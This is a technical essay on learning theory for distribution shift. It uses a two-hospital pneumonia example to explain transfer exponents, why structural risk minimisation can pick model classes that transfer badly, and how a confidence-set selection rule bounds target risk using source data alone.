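The bracket on the right is the excess source risk of $h$ within its class. The left-hand side is how much worse $h$ does on the target than the best source model. It compares $h$ with the best source model rather than the best target model because more source data moves the learner towards the best source model.

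| $\rho_i$ | Target loss at source excess risk 0.01 | Target loss at source excess risk 0.0001 | What 10,000 source cases are worth in target cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 10 |

The table assumes $C_i=1$. Its last column uses a rule of thumb from *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020), in which $n_P$ source cases count as $n_P^{1/\rho}$ target cases. With noisy labels, source excess risk typically shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n_P}$. Halving the target loss then takes 4 times as many source cases when $\rho=1$ and 256 times as many when $\rho=4$.

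The exponent depends mostly on how many source patients lie close to the decision boundary. Suppose both hospitals diagnose pneumonia above 0.5, and hospital B's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A model with a cut-off of 0.55 is wrong for every patient between 0.50 and 0.55, which is 5% of hospital B's patients. How many of hospital A's patients it gets wrong depends on how common such scores are there:

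- If hospital A's scores are also spread evenly, the model is wrong for 1 patient in 20, and the exponent is 1.
- If the density of A's scores falls to zero in proportion to the distance from 0.5, it is wrong for 1 patient in 200, and the exponent is 2.
- If the density falls with the cube of that distance, it is wrong for 1 patient in 20,000, and the exponent is 4.

With an exponent of 4, hospital A would need tens of thousands of cases to expect even one that shows the cut-off is too high. The model would look almost perfect there but still misdiagnose one patient in twenty at hospital B.

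The constant $C_i$ matters too. When hospital B sees only borderline patients, a small error in the cut-off affects ten times as many patients at B as at A, so the exponent is 1 and the constant is 10. The target excess risk is then ten times the source excess risk, but it still shrinks in proportion to it.

The transfer exponent also depends on the direction of transfer, whereas the discrepancy is the same in both directions. If hospital A sees few borderline patients and hospital B sees many, models transfer badly from A to B but well from B to A. When source patients cluster tightly around the boundary, the exponent can fall below 1, which Hanneke and Kpotufe call super-transfer. Source cases can then be more useful for the target than the same number of target cases.

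### Two separate losses

For any model $\hat h$ in class $H_i$, the definition of the exponent splits excess target risk into two parts:

$$\mathcal E_Q(\hat h)\;\le\;\underbrace{\mathcal E_Q(h^*_{P,i})}_{\text{permanent loss}}\;+\;\underbrace{C_i\,\big[R_P(\hat h)-R_P(h^*_{P,i})\big]^{1/\rho_i}}_{\text{conversion loss}} .$$

The permanent loss is the excess target risk of the best source model. More source data can't reduce it, because even a learner who knew $P$ exactly and minimised source risk would incur it. The conversion loss arises because the learner hasn't yet found the best source model. It shrinks as the source sample grows, though very slowly if the exponent is large.

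The most obvious cause of permanent loss is a change in the labelling rule, such as hospital B's higher threshold of 0.6. More source data can then even increase target risk. A small sample from hospital A might produce a cut-off of 0.55, which is wrong for 5% of hospital B's patients, and a larger sample would move the cut-off back to 0.5, which is wrong for 10%.

Permanent loss can also occur under covariate shift if the class doesn't contain the true labelling rule. An example from Ben-David, Luu and colleagues fits the hospitals well. Suppose hospital A's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Patients are healthy up to 0.97 and have pneumonia from 0.97 to 0.99, but those above 0.99 are healthy people with metal implants. Among rules with at most one boundary, the best for hospital A is a cut-off at 0.97, which is wrong only for the implant patients and so has a source risk of 0.01. If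 hospital B treats only implant patients, this rule is wrong for every patient. A class that allows two boundaries contains the true rule, so the permanent loss disappears.

Hospital A can use unlabelled X-rays from hospital B to give more weight to its own cases that resemble B's patients, but it can't determine from those X-rays whether reweighting will lower the target risk. In the implant example, reweighting lowers the target risk from 1 towards 0 as the samples grow. If B's patients with scores above 0.99 all have pneumonia instead, the ordinary model is right about all of them, and reweighting raises the target risk from 0 towards 1. The covariate shift assumption fails in this second case, but the unlabelled X-rays look exactly the same in both.

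When the source has no patients near the boundary, whether a loss counts as permanent loss or conversion loss depends on how ties between models are broken. Suppose both hospitals diagnose pneumonia above 0.5, but hospital A has no patients with scores between 0.4 and 0.6. Every cut-off in that gap has a source risk of zero. Hanneke and colleagues break such ties by defining $h^*_{P,i}$ as the tied model with the highest target risk. If hospital B's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, that model is wrong for 10% of hospital B's patients, and all of this loss counts as permanent.

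Hanneke and colleagues also prove that, in general, no learner can improve on the sum of the two losses by more than a constant factor. Their theorem applies to any class with a VC dimension of at least 9, with the exponent fixed at a value of at least 1 and a fixed limit on the permanent loss. For every learner without target data, there is a source and a target for which the excess target risk reaches a constant fraction of the sum. The theorem guarantees this only with a probability of about 2%, so it does not show that such losses are common.

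### Models that do well despite a large shift

Many models work well on data that look quite unlike their training data, which seems to contradict these results. *Beyond Discrepancy* (Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2024) starts from this observation and points out that most theory bounds target error using a worst-case discrepancy, so it rarely guarantees high accuracy on a target even where models achieve it.

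An upper bound can be far above the true value, as the classical bound is for the borderline patients. Estimating the discrepancy from samples loosens the bound further. In Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues' version, the allowance for sampling error is about 0.26 at 95% confidence, given 10,000 unlabelled X-rays from each hospital and rules with at most one boundary. Hospital A therefore couldn't certify a target risk below 0.26 even for a hospital with exactly the same patients.

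Hanneke and Kpotufe give cases in which a large discrepancy is almost harmless. In one, source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 2, target inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the true cut-off is 0.5. A discrepancy measured against the true rule is 1/4, and it approaches 1/2 as the true cut-off moves towards 0. Yet the transfer exponent is 1 with a constant of 2, so target error is never more than twice source error. In another, source and target inputs lie on two spheres of different sizes with the same centre, and the class consists of flat boundaries through that centre. The two distributions share no inputs, but each rule depends only on an input's direction from the centre, so its error is the same on both spheres. Something similar would happen if hospital B's scanner merely doubled the brightness of every pixel and the model compared only relative brightness.

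A large discrepancy between the source and target distributions doesn't prove that a model will fail on the target. The impossibility theorems don't prove it either, because they show only that every learner has some target on which it fails. A model's success at one distant hospital is evidence about that hospital and others like it, but a bound on source risk doesn't guarantee that the model will succeed at another.

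Bhattacharjee and colleagues use points in a plane to show when source data are enough to classify the target. The learner knows that either the horizontal or the vertical coordinate is enough to classify both source and target correctly, but not which one. If the horizontal coordinate fails to separate the classes in the source data, the learner can rule it out and classify target points by their vertical coordinate, even those far from any source point. If both coordinates separate the source classes perfectly but give opposite answers on the target, the learner is in the same position as hospital A with its two possible versions of hospital B. Unlabelled target points may help if they lie close to source points in only one of the coordinates. In the symmetric case they don't, and the learner needs labelled target points to decide.

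## Why does structural risk minimisation not fix which class is used?

Without target data, SRM "can only guarantee low P-risk, but no specific choice of model class", as Hanneke and colleagues put it. They compare SRM with their own rule, which selects a class by intersecting confidence sets and has a bound on target risk. They say it is unclear whether SRM can match that bound, but they do not prove that it can't.

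With no target data, the bound in question is, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\phi(i_P^*)=\mathcal E_Q(h^*_P)+C_{i_P^*}\Big(\frac{d_{i_P^*}}{n_P}\Big)^{1/(2\rho_{i_P^*})}.$$

This is the permanent loss plus the conversion loss for the source-optimal class, when source excess risk shrinks like $\sqrt{d/n_P}$.

### Why a larger class can transfer worse

Suppose SRM selects a class no larger than $H_{i_P^*}$. Because the classes are nested, the selected model $\hat h$ also belongs to $H_{i_P^*}$, so the transfer exponent of $H_{i_P^*}$ applies to it, whatever the smaller class's own exponent is. SRM's oracle inequality bounds $\mathcal E_P(\hat h)$, which bounds the conversion loss and therefore the target risk.

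If SRM selects a larger class, $\hat h$ may lie outside $H_{i_P^*}$, and only the larger class's exponent applies. Hanneke and colleagues point out that, when each class has a single best source model, an exponent that is valid for a larger class is also valid for $H_{i_P^*}$. An exponent that is valid for $H_{i_P^*}$ need not be valid for the larger class, which contains extra rules that may transfer badly.

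Suppose both hospitals diagnose pneumonia when a patient's score is above 0.5, so $i_P^*=1$. Hospital B's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, but very high scores are rare at hospital A. For any $s$ up to 0.5, the share of A's patients who score within $s$ of the maximum is $s^4$. A's patients who score below 0.5 are spread evenly over that range.

A rule with one boundary can't misdiagnose everyone above 0.8 without also misdiagnosing everyone between 0.5 and 0.8. These two groups make up about 6% of hospital A's patients, so the mistake would be obvious there. A rule with two boundaries can diagnose pneumonia between 0.5 and 0.8 and call everyone above 0.8 healthy. It misdiagnoses only 16 in 10,000 patients at hospital A but one in five at hospital B.

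The exponent is 1 for $H_1$, with a constant of 8, and the exponent is 4 for $H_2$. A source excess risk of 0.0016 therefore limits the target excess risk to about 0.013 in $H_1$, but in $H_2$ the target excess risk can still be 0.2. A model selected from $H_2$ might not make this mistake, but low source risk no longer rules it out.

### How over-selection happens

Over-selection means choosing a class larger than $H_{i_P^*}$. It can't happen if the source-optimal model is never wrong on the source, because that model then has no training errors, and a larger class has a larger penalty without fitting the data any better. With noisy labels, a larger class can fit some of the noise, and SRM selects it if this reduces the training error by more than the penalty increases.

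The extra penalty for a larger class can be very small. With 10,000 source cases and a penalty of $\sqrt{d/n_P}$, neighbouring classes with VC dimensions 10 and 11 have penalties of 0.0316 and 0.0332, a difference of about 0.0015, or 15 training errors. A deviation bound as large as the second penalty allows chance to change the comparison between two rules by about 330 training errors, so the bound can't rule out over-selection.

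A fluctuation as large as 330 is rare. *Fast Rates for Estimation Error and Oracle Inequalities for Model Selection* (2008) notes that penalties based on the largest possible deviation often overstate the estimation error. But a fluctuation of 16 is enough here, and ordinary data can produce one.

Suppose hospital A's diagnoses below 0.9 follow a clear pattern with nine boundaries, and patients between the ninth boundary and 0.9 are healthy. Of its 10,000 patients, 1,000 score above 0.9, and each of these has a 49% chance of pneumonia. The best source rule classifies them all as healthy, so it needs only the nine boundaries. If at least 508 of the 1,000 have pneumonia, a tenth boundary at 0.9 reduces training errors by at least 16, and SRM selects a class that is too large. This happens with probability about 13%. The total probability of selecting too large a class is higher, because the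 extra boundary could also go elsewhere.

Calling these patients ill adds only 0.002 to the source risk, which is well within SRM's guarantee. If half of hospital B's patients score above 0.9 and all of that half are healthy, the same mistake adds 0.5 to the target risk. A rule with nine boundaries could make this mistake only by failing to fit part of the clear pattern.

More source data solves the problem when the chance of pneumonia is 49%, because the slight majority of healthy patients eventually becomes detectable. It does not solve it when the chance is exactly 50%, because the penalty step and the random fluctuation, measured in numbers of training errors, both grow in proportion to $\sqrt{n_P}$. The probability that a boundary at 0.9 leads to over-selection therefore stays at about 31%, however many patients hospital A examines.

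The problem was milder in the experiments by Kearns and colleagues on 100 alternating segments. With 20% label noise, their version of Vapnik's penalty selected too few boundaries at first, roughly 40 with 500 examples, then reached the correct 100 with about 1,500 and stayed there. Every label had an 80% chance of being right, so adding a false segment could rarely remove more than a few training errors. The task is harder when the labels are close to coin tosses.

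Even on this problem, the selected class depended heavily on the selection rule. When the researchers halved the penalty, the procedure added boundaries sooner, which helped with small samples, but it then used well over 100 and predicted worse. Cross-validation also overshot 100, though by less, and did not settle there. Minimum description length, which selects the rule that takes the least space to encode together with its mistakes, used about 650 boundaries with 2,000 examples because it was encoding the noise.

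### Would a heavier penalty help?

A heavier penalty can prevent over-selection if it rises steeply enough from class to class. The argument below is a short calculation, not a published theorem. It starts from a deviation bound that Hanneke and colleagues take from Vapnik and Chervonenkis. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the source sample, every pair of rules $h,h'$ in every class $H_j$ satisfies

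$$R_P(h)-R_P(h')\le \hat R_P(h)-\hat R_P(h')+\mathrm{dev}_j .$$

In its simplest form, $\mathrm{dev}_j$ is of order $\sqrt{d_j/n_P}$, apart from a logarithmic factor. Suppose SRM selects $\hat h$ from a class $H_j$ with $j>i_P^*$. Both $\hat h$ and $h^*_P$ belong to $H_j$, so

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{pen}_j-\mathrm{pen}_{i_P^*}
&\le \hat R_P(h^*_P)-\hat R_P(\hat h) && \text{(SRM minimised the sum)}\\
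&\le R_P(h^*_P)-R_P(\hat h)+\mathrm{dev}_j && \text{(the deviation bound)}\\
&\le \mathrm{dev}_j && \text{(no rule has lower source risk than } h^*_P\text{).}
\end{aligned}
$$

If the penalty difference is greater than $\mathrm{dev}_j$ for every larger class, SRM can't select any of them while the deviation bound holds.

Now set $\mathrm{pen}_i=K\,\mathrm{dev}_i$ and suppose the VC dimension quadruples from each class to the next. Ignoring the logarithm, $\mathrm{dev}$ doubles each time, so the penalty difference is at least $K\,\mathrm{dev}_j/2$. This exceeds $\mathrm{dev}_j$ whenever $K>2$. For other growth factors $r$, the condition is $K>\sqrt r/(\sqrt r-1)$:

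| Growth in VC dimension from class to class | $K$ must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times (for example, from 10 to 11) | 21.5 |
| 2 times | 3.4 |
| 4 times | 2 |
| 9 times | 1.5 |

The logarithmic factor raises these values a little. For example, with 10,000 cases and $\delta=0.05$, the step from VC dimension 10 to 40 requires a $K$ of about 2.3.

The heavier penalty still gives a bound on source risk. When SRM selects a class no larger than $H_{i_P^*}$, the deviation bound for that class gives $\mathcal E_P(\hat h)\le (K+1)\,\mathrm{dev}_{i_P^*}$. Substituting this into the conversion loss gives

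$$\mathcal E_Q(\hat h)\le \mathcal E_Q(h^*_P)+C_{i_P^*}\big[(K+1)\,\mathrm{dev}_{i_P^*}\big]^{1/\rho_{i_P^*}} .$$

So for classes that grow this fast, SRM achieves the bound $\phi(i_P^*)$, up to constants and logarithms. But it also tends to underfit more, because doubling the penalty roughly quadruples the number of cases SRM needs before it accepts a given increase in complexity.

A smaller multiplier is enough to limit source risk alone. For penalised least squares, a regression method, *Concentration inequalities and cut-off phenomena for penalized model selection* (2025) proves an oracle inequality for every $K$ above 1. Its $K$ multiplies a different quantity, based on the noise variance and the model's dimension, so the two thresholds aren't directly comparable. The condition $K > 1$ also doesn't require the penalty to rise by more than a deviation bound between neighbouring classes.

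### Hierarchies that grow slowly

The VC dimension of the decision-boundary classes grows by one at a time, which is much too slow for a moderate $K$. Hospital A could keep only the classes with VC dimensions 2, 8, 32, 128 and so on. But if the best source rule has 99 boundaries, the smallest remaining class that contains it allows 127. The resulting bound has the exponent of the 127-boundary class, which may be worse than that of the 99-boundary class.

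Structural risk minimisation could instead keep every class and make each penalty slightly larger than the sum of all the deviation bounds up to that class. This prevents over-selection but makes the penalty grow like $d^{3/2}/\sqrt{n_P}$ instead of $\sqrt{d/n_P}$. For 99 boundaries, ignoring logarithms, reducing the penalty to 0.1 would take about 45 million cases, compared with 10,000 for the ordinary penalty.

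### Faster rates when labels are less noisy

The calculation also gives only the square-root rate for source risk. The rule of Hanneke and colleagues achieves a faster rate when every rule with nearly optimal source risk agrees with the best rule on almost all patients. In the most favourable case, source excess risk shrinks like $d/n_P$ instead of $\sqrt{d/n_P}$. With a VC dimension of 20, a million source cases and an exponent of 2, the conversion loss is then about 0.004 instead of 0.067, ignoring constants and logarithms.

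SRM can match this faster rate if the best source rule makes no errors. Over-selection is then impossible, so hospital A can use a penalty of order $d/n_P$, including the logarithmic factor. The more precise form of the deviation bound, which depends on how often two rules disagree, then gives a source risk of the same order. This too is a calculation rather than a published result.

With noisy labels, a penalty as small as $d/n_P$ is risky unless hospital A knows something about the noise. It reduces the step between VC dimensions 10 and 11 to a single training error. In the example with a 49% chance of pneumonia, the probability that a boundary at 0.9 causes over-selection rises from 13% to about 25%. A larger multiple of $d/n_P$ could prevent this, but the multiple needed depends on the noise level, which is unknown.

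Arlot and Bartlett (2008) show in *Margin-adaptive model selection in statistical learning* how to set a penalty without knowing the noise level. Their penalties use the data to estimate how much training error can differ from risk among the good rules in each class. For nested classes, these penalties give nearly the best available rate of source risk, even when the noise condition is much more favourable in small classes than in large ones. They also prove that no selection procedure can always do this for classes that aren't nested. The result for nested classes bounds source risk but not the size of the selected class, so it leaves open whether SRM can match the confidence-set rule at the faster rates.

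### Finding the right class or predicting well

Two older selection criteria, AIC and BIC, can conflict in a related way. Both measure fit by $-2$ times the log-likelihood, add a penalty for each parameter, and select the model with the smallest total. The penalty per parameter is 2 for AIC and $\ln n$ for BIC, where $n$ is the sample size.

Suppose two models differ by one parameter that is really zero. In large samples, AIC includes the useless parameter about 16% of the time, and more data does not lower this rate. BIC includes it about 3% of the time with 100 observations and 0.24% of the time with 10,000. BIC is therefore consistent, which means its probability of selecting the smallest true model approaches 1 as the sample grows.

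This increases BIC's error when the parameter is small but not zero. Suppose its standard error is $1/\sqrt n$ and its true value is just below $\sqrt{\ln n/n}$. BIC then often leaves it out, which causes a squared error of almost $\ln n/n$, whereas estimating it would cause an average squared error of only $1/n$. With 10,000 observations, the error from omission is about nine times as large, and the ratio grows with the sample size.

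Yang (2005), in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?*, proves that this conflict is general in regression. Under any consistent selection criterion, worst-case prediction error converges more slowly than the optimal rate. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* calls this the AIC-BIC dilemma, but notes that a method can sometimes combine the strengths of both. *Model Selection Techniques* (2018) distinguishes prediction that is optimal in the worst case, which Yang's theorem covers, from prediction that matches the best candidate model for one fixed distribution.

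Averaging models can sometimes avoid the conflict. *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (2008) describes a method that allows the best-predicting model to change as the sample grows. Its averaged predictions reach the optimal worst-case rate in some settings, and selecting a model with it is consistent in typical parametric settings. This only partly helps hospital A, because an average of several classifiers may not belong to $H_{i_P^*}$, so that class's transfer exponent need not apply to it.

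However, hospital A can achieve transfer without identifying the source-optimal class $H_{i_P^*}$ if it selects a class no larger than that one and a model with low source risk. Identifying the source-optimal class is harder because the hospital must also rule out smaller classes that are almost as good. *Distribution-free Deviation Bounds of Learning via Model Selection with Cross-validation Risk Estimation* shows that the precision sufficient for identification depends on the gap between the lowest risk overall and the lowest risk in any class without an optimal rule. Since this gap depends on the unknown distribution, no fixed sample size is enough for every source.

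Suppose a ninth boundary corrects the diagnosis of only one in 10,000 of hospital A's patients. With a penalty of $\sqrt{d/n_P}$, SRM would usually leave that boundary out until the sample reached about 2.6 million cases. SRM would then have failed to identify the nine-boundary class, but the omission adds only 0.0001 to the source risk. The exponent of the nine-boundary class also still applies to the simpler rule.

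Yang's theorem therefore does not rule out a target guarantee for SRM. It concerns exact identification in regression, and its lower bound allows a method whose rate is worse than optimal by only a logarithmic factor. With high probability, the confidence-set rule selects an index at or below $i_P^*$, and it achieves a nearly optimal source-risk rate.

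## What can be guaranteed about the target from source data alone?

Using source data alone, a learner can find a model whose excess target risk is guaranteed to be at most that of the source-optimal model plus a conversion loss that shrinks as the source sample grows. Hanneke and colleagues prove this for their confidence-set rule, which works without advance knowledge of the source-optimal class, the label noise or the transfer exponent. Hospital A still can't compute the bound, because the bound depends on how the two hospitals are related.

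### Lepski's method

The rule resembles Lepski's method, which *Smoothness Adaptive Hypothesis Transfer Learning* (2024) traces to a 1991 paper. The method puts confidence intervals around a range of estimates, from stable but crude to flexible but noisy, and accepts the most stable one that is compatible with all the noisier ones. Suppose hospital A estimates a patient's chance of pneumonia by averaging the diagnoses of the $k$ patients with the most similar scores. The average is noisy when $k$ is small, but raising $k$ includes less similar patients. The version in *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification* (2019) raises $k$ one step at a time, intersects all the intervals so far, and stops when the intersection lies entirely on one side of 1/2. With intervals of 0.30 to 0.90, 0.45 to 0.80 and 0.55 to 0.75, it stops at the third and diagnoses pneumonia. *Learning from MOM's principles*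 (2017) uses sets of models instead of intervals and picks a model from their intersection, as Hanneke and colleagues do.

### The rule without target data

When $n_Q=0$, the rule has three steps.

1. In each class $H_i$, find the model $\hat h_i$ with the lowest training error. Keep every model in the class whose training error is statistically indistinguishable from that of $\hat h_i$, and call the resulting set $\hat H_i$.
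2. Find the smallest index $\hat\imath$ for which $\hat H_{\hat\imath}, \hat H_{\hat\imath+1}, \dots$ all have at least one model in common.
3. Return any model that belongs to all of these sets.

(The full version then compares the returned model with one trained on target data.) The surviving set for each class is

$$\hat H_i=\Big\{h\in H_i:\ \hat R_P(h)-\hat R_P(\hat h_i)\le C\sqrt{\hat D(h,\hat h_i)\,A_i}+c\,A_i\Big\},\qquad A_i=\frac{d_i\ln(n_P/d_i)+\ln(1/\delta_i)}{n_P}.$$

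Here $\hat D(h,\hat h_i)$ is the share of training cases on which the two models disagree, $C$ and $c$ are constants from the theory, and $A_i$ is the square of the penalty $\mathrm{pen}_i$ from the SRM proof. The right-hand side of the inequality is the allowance for chance. It is smaller when the two models rarely disagree, because their training errors can differ only on the cases where they disagree. With 10,000 cases, at most 10 boundaries, $\delta=0.05$ and both constants set to 1, the allowance is 0.099 for a model that disagrees with $\hat h_i$ on every case. It falls to 0.037 if they disagree on 10% of cases and to 0.017 if they disagree on 1%.

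These allowances are large enough to prevent the over-selection in the earlier example. SRM added a tenth boundary for the 10% of patients above 0.9 if doing so removed at least 16 training errors. The confidence-set rule would keep the nine-boundary model in $\hat H_{10}$ unless the difference exceeded about 370 errors.

### A small example

Suppose $H_1$ contains one model, $a$. $H_2$ adds $b$ and $c$, and $H_3$ adds $d$. The training errors of $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are 0.300, 0.200, 0.205 and 0.190. To keep the arithmetic short, each class has one number that is both SRM's penalty and the rule's allowance.

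| Class | Penalty or allowance | Lowest training error | SRM total | Surviving set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $H_1$ | 0.020 | 0.300 ($a$) | 0.320 | $\{a\}$ |
| $H_2$ | 0.025 | 0.200 ($b$) | 0.225 | $\{b,c\}$ |
| $H_3$ | 0.030 | 0.190 ($d$) | 0.220 | $\{b,c,d\}$ |

SRM returns $d$, which has the smallest total. The three surviving sets have no model in common, because $a$ is not in the second or third. The last two sets share $b$ and $c$, so the confidence-set rule stops at the second class and returns either $b$ or $c$.

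If $d$'s advantage of 0.010 is due to chance and $H_2$ is the source-optimal class, SRM has chosen a class that is too large, and $d$ may transfer badly. If $d$ is the best source model, the confidence-set rule has chosen a class that is too small, but $b$ and $c$ belong to $\hat H_3$, so their source risk is close to $d$'s. The allowances shrink with more data. If $d$'s advantage persists, $b$ and $c$ eventually drop out of $\hat H_3$, and the rule selects the third class.

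### Why the chosen class is not too large

The proof shows that the source-optimal model $h^*_P$ belongs to $\hat H_j$ for every $j\ge i_P^*$. Hanneke and colleagues give the argument for target samples, then apply it to source samples. The argument uses the more precise form of the deviation bound from the previous section, which holds for all pairs of models at once with probability at least $1-\delta$.

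Take any class $H_j$ with $j\ge i_P^*$. Because the classes are nested, $H_j$ contains both $h^*_P$ and its own best-fitting model $\hat h_j$. With suitable constants,

$$
\begin{aligned}
\hat R_P(h^*_P)-\hat R_P(\hat h_j)
&\le R_P(h^*_P)-R_P(\hat h_j)+C\sqrt{\hat D(h^*_P,\hat h_j)A_j}+cA_j && \text{(the deviation bound)}\\
&\le C\sqrt{\hat D(h^*_P,\hat h_j)A_j}+cA_j && \text{(no model has lower source risk than } h^*_P\text{).}
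\end{aligned}
$$

The last line is the condition for $h^*_P$ to belong to $\hat H_j$. So $h^*_P$ is in every set from $i_P^*$ upwards, and the smallest index $\hat\imath$ from which all the sets share a model satisfies $\hat\imath\le i_P^*$.

The rule can return a model other than $h^*_P$. But since $\hat\imath\le i_P^*$, the returned model $\hat h$ belongs to every surviving set from index $\hat\imath$ upwards, including $\hat H_{i_P^*}$. The transfer exponent of $H_{i_P^*}$ therefore applies to $\hat h$, which SRM does not guarantee in general for the model it returns.

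### The noise parameter

How close $\hat h$ comes to the best source risk depends on the noise parameter $\beta$, a number between 0 and 1. The class $H_{i_P^*}$ has noise parameter $\beta$ if, for some constant $C_\beta$, every model $h$ in it satisfies

$$\Pr_P[h\neq h^*_P]\le C_\beta\,\mathcal E_P(h)^{\beta}.$$

A large $\beta$ means that a model with nearly optimal source risk must agree with $h^*_P$ about almost every patient. Three versions of hospital A show the range:

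- Every diagnosis is wrong with probability 0.2, as in the experiment with 100 segments. A model that disagrees with the true rule about a patient is wrong 80% of the time instead of 20%. Excess risk is then 0.6 times the share of disagreements, and $\beta=1$.
- Scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the chance of pneumonia equals the score. The best cut-off is 0.5. A cut-off of 0.6 changes the diagnosis of 10% of patients but adds only 0.01 to the risk, because most of these cases are close to coin tosses. In general the share of disagreements is the square root of the excess risk, so $\beta=1/2$.
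- For one group of patients, the diagnosis is exactly a coin toss, and the class contains two best models that differ only on that group. They disagree but have the same risk, so no positive $\beta$ works. The condition always holds with $\beta=0$ and $C_\beta=1$, since a probability can't exceed 1.

Only noise that models in $H_{i_P^*}$ can fit affects $\beta$. In the over-selection example, if the labels of patients above 0.9 are exact coin tosses, $\beta$ falls to 0 in the ten-boundary class but not in the nine-boundary class, because fitting the other patients uses all nine boundaries.

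### The target bound

Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest excess source risk of any model in $\hat H_{i_P^*}$, and write $A$ for $A_{i_P^*}$. Every model in this set has a training error within the allowance of the lowest one in its class, so it is also within the allowance of $h^*_P$'s training error. The deviation bound turns this into a limit on source risk, and the noise condition limits the disagreements under the square root. Up to constants, the result is

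$$\varepsilon\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\varepsilon^{\beta}A}+A .$$

If the square root is the larger term, squaring both sides and dividing by $\varepsilon^\beta$ gives $\varepsilon^{2-\beta}\lesssim A$, so $\varepsilon\lesssim A^{1/(2-\beta)}$. If $A$ is the larger term, the same bound holds because $A$ is at most 1 in any useful case. The definition of the transfer exponent then converts source risk into target risk:

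$$\mathcal E_Q(\hat h)\;\le\;\mathcal E_Q(h^*_P)\;+\;C_0\,C_{i_P^*}\Big(\frac{d_{i_P^*}\ln(n_P/\delta_{i_P^*})}{n_P}\Big)^{1/((2-\beta)\rho_{i_P^*})}.$$

Here $C_0$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the hospitals. Hanneke and colleagues state their theorem with probability at least $1-3\delta$ because the full version also uses two target samples. Without those samples, the bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, because both halves of the proof rely on the same source event. When $\beta=0$, the bound equals $\phi(i_P^*)$ from the previous section.

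The following table shows the second term for a class with VC dimension 10 and 10,000 source cases, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Noise parameter | $\rho=1$ | $\rho=2$ | $\rho=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta=0$ | 0.032 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| $\beta=1/2$ | 0.010 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| $\beta=1$ | 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.18 |

The noise parameter and the transfer exponent enter the rate only through the product $(2-\beta)\rho$. Clean labels can therefore make up for a transfer exponent twice as large, as the two entries of 0.18 show. Hospital A doesn't have to estimate either quantity to run the rule, because the allowance already uses the disagreements in its data.

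### The price in source risk

The bound does not specify its constants, and with realistic amounts of data the rule can be much more cautious than SRM. The example with 100 alternating segments shows roughly how much. The figures below are a calculation with $C=c=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, not a published experiment.

With 10,000 cases, SRM with the penalty $\mathrm{pen}_i$ picks the correct 99 boundaries and has a source risk of about 0.20. The confidence-set rule picks a model with about 47 boundaries. The best such model gets 26 of the 100 segments wrong, which raises its training error by about 0.156. This is within the allowance of about 0.158 for the 99-boundary class, so the model stays in the confidence set, although its source risk is about 0.36.

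The rule would use all 99 boundaries only with about 480,000 cases or more. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since the excess source risk of 0.156 is only about three times $A_{99}$. But if hospital B's patients were just like hospital A's, SRM would give hospital B a much better model than the rule would at 10,000 cases. The rule helps hospital B only when models from classes beyond $H_{i_P^*}$ transfer badly and SRM would have picked one of them.

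### Why the bound gives hospital A no number

The bound contains $\mathcal E_Q(h^*_P)$, $\rho_{i_P^*}$ and $C_{i_P^*}$, which all depend on the target. More generally, hospital A would need to bound the weak modulus of transfer, which *Help Me Help You* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2026) defines as the largest excess target risk among models in a class whose excess source risk is at most $\varepsilon$. If hospital A knows only that its model meets this source limit, the weak modulus is the best possible bound on the model's excess target risk. The discrepancy and the transfer exponent both give upper bounds on the weak modulus.

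For one-boundary rules and the earlier examples, the weak modulus is easy to calculate:

| Hospital B | $\varepsilon=0.01$ | $\varepsilon=0.001$ | Limit as $\varepsilon\to 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees only borderline patients | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Diagnoses pneumonia only above 0.6 | 0.11 | 0.101 | 0.10 |
| Two scores, $h_1$ is right, $\alpha=0.3$ | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Two scores, $h_2$ is right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

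The first two rows have the same source distribution, and so do the last two, so hospital A can't determine from source data which row applies. The theorem is true in every row, but it guarantees low target risk only if the source-optimal model does well at hospital B and the exponent isn't too large.

The rule's choice also does not depend on which class would suit hospital B. As the source sample grows, every class below $i_P^*$ eventually fails the test in step 2, because its best model's source risk is higher by a fixed amount while the allowances shrink towards zero. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the rule then selects $i_P^*$, even if a smaller class would transfer better.

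### Can anyone run it?

Hanneke and colleagues report no experiments and give no method for computing the surviving sets. No one seems to have published a test of the rule on a general hierarchy of model classes.

Step 2 requires searching for one model that belongs to infinitely many sets, though in practice the number is finite. If the logarithm in $A_i$ is kept at 1 or above, as is usual, the allowance is at least 1 once the VC dimension reaches $n_P$, so all models in such a class survive. That still leaves up to 10,000 classes in the decision-boundary example.

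A simpler version of the rule avoids intersecting sets of models by replacing the allowance in each class $H_j$ with the single number $\mathrm{dev}_j$, which covers even models that disagree about everyone. A model from $H_i$ belongs to all the later sets if its training error is at most $\hat R_P(\hat h_j)+\mathrm{dev}_j$ for every $j\ge i$. If any model in $H_i$ meets this condition, the best-fitting one does. Hospital A therefore needs only the lowest training error in each class, and it picks the smallest class that comes within $\mathrm{dev}_j$ of every larger class $H_j$. The same proof gives the target bound with $\beta=0$, but not the faster rates. This simplification follows from the definitions and is not a published result.

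Even the simpler version is difficult to apply to neural networks, because ordinary training doesn't guarantee the lowest training error in a class. If training falls short of that minimum, $h^*_P$ still survives, because the deviation bound covers every pair of models. However, worse models may also survive, and the bound on source risk weakens by the amount of the shortfall.

Large VC dimensions are a more basic obstacle. With a VC dimension of one million, two million cases and constants of 1, a model with a training error of 0.9 can survive even if the best-fitting network makes no errors. If all the classes are this large, the rule will usually stop at the first one and may return a very poor model. Tighter deviation bounds would help, and the survival proof would work with any bound that holds for all pairs of models at once.

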